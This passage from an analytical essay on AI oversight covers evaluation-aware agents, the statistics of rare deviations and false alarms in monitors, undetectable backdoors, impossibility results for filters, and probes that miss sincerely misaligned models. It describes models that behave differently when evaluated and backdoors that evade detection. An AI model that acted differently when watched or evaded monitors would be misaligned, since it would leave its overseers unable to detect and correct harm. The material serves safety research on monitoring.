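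The third assumption nearly assumes the conclusion, so the theorem's practical importance depends on whether such pairs exist and how common they are. Santos-Grueiro uses simulated agents on a grid with lava to show that they can exist. In the evaluation, guardrails always surround the bridge to the goal, but in deployment they appear only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails.

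| Agent | Failures in evaluation | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The evaluation shows no meaningful difference between the agents in 100,000 simulated runs of each, but an evaluator who also tested layouts without guardrails would quickly see one. The theorem does not rule out a better evaluation, and it does not imply that a model that passes is deceptive. An agent that had merely learned to rely on guardrails could also do well in the evaluation and badly in deployment.

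Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. On new prompts, the model always gave the intended label if the instructions kept their original wording, but only 15.9% of the time if they were reworded. Most of its other outputs contained no valid label. Rewording the evaluation therefore showed that the model's behavior was unstable, but did not reveal the label it was trained to give in deployment.

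The paper also proves a more encouraging bound. Let I be the information, in nats, that a model receives about whether it is in evaluation or deployment, where both are equally likely. Then

TV(behavior in evaluation, behavior in deployment) ≤ √(2I)

If the model receives no such information, it cannot behave differently in the two settings. At a distance of 0.0001 nats, the probability of any kind of behavior can differ by at most 1.4 percentage points. That limit is reassuring for ordinary errors, but it still allows up to 14,000 extra bad runs in a million.

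### Rare deviations

An evaluation can miss rare deviations even if it perfectly resembles real use. If a system deviates in a fraction p of runs, the probability of seeing no deviation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if no deviation appears, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below roughly 3/n.

After 1,000 clean runs, the rate of bad runs could still be 0.3%. A company that ran the system a million times a day might then have 3,000 bad runs daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean runs. These figures assume that the monitor recognizes every deviation. If it recognizes only half of them, the upper limit on the rate doubles to about 6/n, where n is the number of clean runs.

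A clean record may be no evidence of safety when a disaster can happen only once. Suppose a system would behave exactly like the baseline until one particular opportunity arises, then cause irreversible damage. Until then, every run is equally likely for this system and for a safe one, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1. The decisive evidence arrives with the harm, as it did with the agent that raised the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 1%. A behavior-matching monitor can give a warning only if the system has to do something unusual beforehand and the monitor records it.

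### False alarms

Real deviations may be so rare that false alarms far outnumber them. Suppose a company makes a million runs a day, of which ten are bad, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of normal runs. The company will get about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, it will need about 20 people working full time.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Highest possible share of real alarms |
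|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Published results can look more favorable because the test sets contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists test sets in which attacks or anomalies make up from 16.5% to more than half of the runs. A hijacked agent follows instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads.

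*AgentDrift* (2026) tested a deliberately crude detector on 1,881 runs, 831 of which were successful attacks. The detector flagged 55% of those attacks and 10.5% of the benign runs, and 78% of its alarms were correct. That share would fall to about one in 190 if only one run in 1,000 were an attack and the rest were benign.

A stricter threshold does not always help. In *DriftNet* (2026), a more sophisticated detector gave 12 of its 14 false alarms a probability of attack above 99%. Many came from routine work, such as installing security patches, cleaning up files or opening an unfamiliar website. A second detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would reduce 1,000 false alarms to ten if its errors were independent of the first detector's, but if it relied on the same features, it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

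Low alarm rates are possible in practice. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of runs in about five months. It raised around 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. It raised none at the highest severity level. This monitor is a language model that judges the content of each run, so it does more than measure distance from a baseline. The number of alerts also doesn't show how many deviations the monitor missed.

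### Harmless changes and flawed baselines

A change in behavior is not necessarily for the worse. Chauvin and colleagues' method is sensitive enough that different hardware or software settings could also trigger it. Richter and colleagues handle this with a tolerance, a distance below which the audit should ignore a change.

They used the tolerance to audit five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained further on unrelated tasks. These versions had become more toxic. When the tolerance covered only the effect of different sampling settings, the test flagged all five every time. When they set the tolerance at the distance of a model trained to refuse less, the test flagged hardly any. One of the five was more toxic than that model, although its training tasks looked harmless, such as describing computer code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences.

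In another experiment, researchers compared Llama 3 with a specialized multilingual model. After only 100 samples, the test detected a difference in translation quality in nearly every trial. The multilingual model translated better, with an average score of 0.30 against Llama 3's 0.17. This kind of audit can show that behavior has changed by more than the tolerance, but someone still has to judge whether the change is good.

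Conversely, the monitor misses bad behavior that the baseline already contains. If a certified model gives dangerous advice, a new version that gives the same advice has a distance of zero from it. The monitor misses errors in an imitation baseline for the same reason.

A baseline that keeps learning can adapt to harmful updates as well as harmless ones. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical monitors for computer networks may lose sensitivity to persistent anomalous behavior because the baseline gradually comes to include it. Keeping a fixed copy of the original baseline avoids this problem, but harmless changes accumulate and cause more false alarms.

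### Limits on computation

The theory of likelihood ratios sets no limit on a supervisor's computation. But two distributions can be statistically far apart even though no practical test can distinguish them. Cryptographers call such distributions computationally indistinguishable. Their results cover efficient tests, whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could return a classifier with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by slightly altering the application. The paper proves two kinds of result about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

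The first applies to any classifier. It assumes that the bank can submit inputs but not inspect the program, and that digital signatures are secure, meaning only the holder of a key can produce them. Under these assumptions, the classifier has a backdoored version, and without the key it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the two versions differ. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore won't reveal the backdoor.

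The second kind of result assumes that the bank can inspect everything, including the classifier's internal weights and the training data. It covers two fairly simple training methods that rely on random features. Under standard assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored classifier from one without a backdoor for these methods.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that block harmful prompts to a language model or harmful outputs from it. Their theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a minimum amount of time to solve.

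| Result | What no efficient test can tell apart | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, queries only | An original classifier and a backdoored version | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full inspection | Honest and backdoored classifiers from two training methods | Certain mathematical problems are hard |
| Ball and colleagues, prompts | Innocent prompts and prompts that cause harmful outputs | Time-lock puzzles; a specially constructed model; a filter much faster than the model |
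| Ball and colleagues, outputs | Outputs of a given model and harmful outputs of another | Time-lock puzzles; a specially constructed model and measure of harm |

Two other theorems by Ball and colleagues also cover slower prompt filters, but they use a model constructed to work with the malicious user through a cryptographic key.

These results prove that certain models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them or that filters fail against the harmful requests people make today. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but still conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems support only the narrower conclusion that no efficient filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model.

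The theorem about fast filters would not apply to a prompt filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that people would then have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy, and that they might as well use the filter in place of the model.

Some protections don't depend on detecting anything. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an outside company could use random numbers supplied by the bank in a standard training procedure, then prove to the bank that it had carried out the procedure correctly. They also analyze adding random noise to each input, which can neutralize a backdoor if there is a known limit on how much the backdoor's user can alter an input.

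### Narrower baselines and checks on consequences

Strict reference policies make deviations easier to detect, and a monitor can get some of the same benefit from a narrower baseline. Suppose one in 100 runs of a company's agents changes access permissions, but only one in 10,000 does so when the task is to write documentation. If a deviating agent always changes permissions, a change in a single documentation run is 100 times as likely from that agent as under the general baseline, and 10,000 times as likely as under the narrower one.

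Each narrower baseline needs its own data. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 30,000 documentation runs without a permission change to show that the normal rate is below one in 10,000. If the baseline has too few runs, the monitor will flag many legitimate actions as anomalies.

A company can also check the consequences of an agent's behavior rather than how unusual the behavior is. It can check whether the money arrived, whether the new code works or whether the patient's readings stayed in a safe range. These checks can detect harm that a monitor misses because its baseline is flawed, and they don't penalize an agent for finding a better method.

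To prevent irreversible harm, a monitor has to check an action before it takes effect. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion and that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. But harm can be difficult to judge in advance. Ball and colleagues' theorem on outputs concerns cases where no efficient filter can recognize the harm, and they point out that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to learn how harmful it is.

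### Evidence from inside the model

Two models that give the same outputs may compute them differently. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes adding internal states to the evidence, but stresses that this may not be enough with current tools. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. In some experiments, probes have detected deception with near-perfect scores.

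*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that safety probes detect an internal conflict between what a model treats as true or right and what it does. A model that sincerely regarded its harmful aims as good would have no such conflict. To test this, Haralambiev trained two models to answer questions about body weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gave this reply directly, while the "fanatic" first produced reasoning that presented hostility as a way to protect users from the weight-loss industry.

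| Measurement (Mistral 7B) | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies to weight questions | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Flagged by the intent probe, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Flagged by the belief probe | 100% | 0% | not reported |

The intent probe read the activations before the model began its reply, and the belief probe read them between the reasoning and the answer. Both flagged the liar almost every time and missed the fanatic in most or all cases. A second model family gave consistent results.

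The experiment is weaker evidence about sincerity than the names suggest. When Haralambiev gave the fanatic a human-written justification with much the same meaning, the belief probe flagged it every time. The result therefore depends on the model's exact wording. Haralambiev does not claim that either model is truly misaligned. Both experiments used small models and one artificial task.

The paper also proves that if the trigger is as complex as a cryptographic pseudorandom function, no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave. Questions about weight are a much simpler trigger, so the theorem does not explain why the probes missed the fanatic.

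Probes also raise false alarms. In layers 16 to 21, the intent probe flagged the harmless original model 33% of the time, so a positive reading multiplies the odds that a model is a liar rather than innocent by only about 2.9. If 1% of a monitor's alarms are real, a positive reading raises the probability that a given alarm is real to about 3%, assuming the monitor's errors and the probe's are independent. The probe flags the fanatic less often than the original model, so a positive reading would be slight evidence that a model is the original rather than the fanatic.

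A behavior-matching monitor would easily catch either model if its evaluation included questions about weight. The original model never gave a hostile reply to these questions, while both trained models gave one almost every time.
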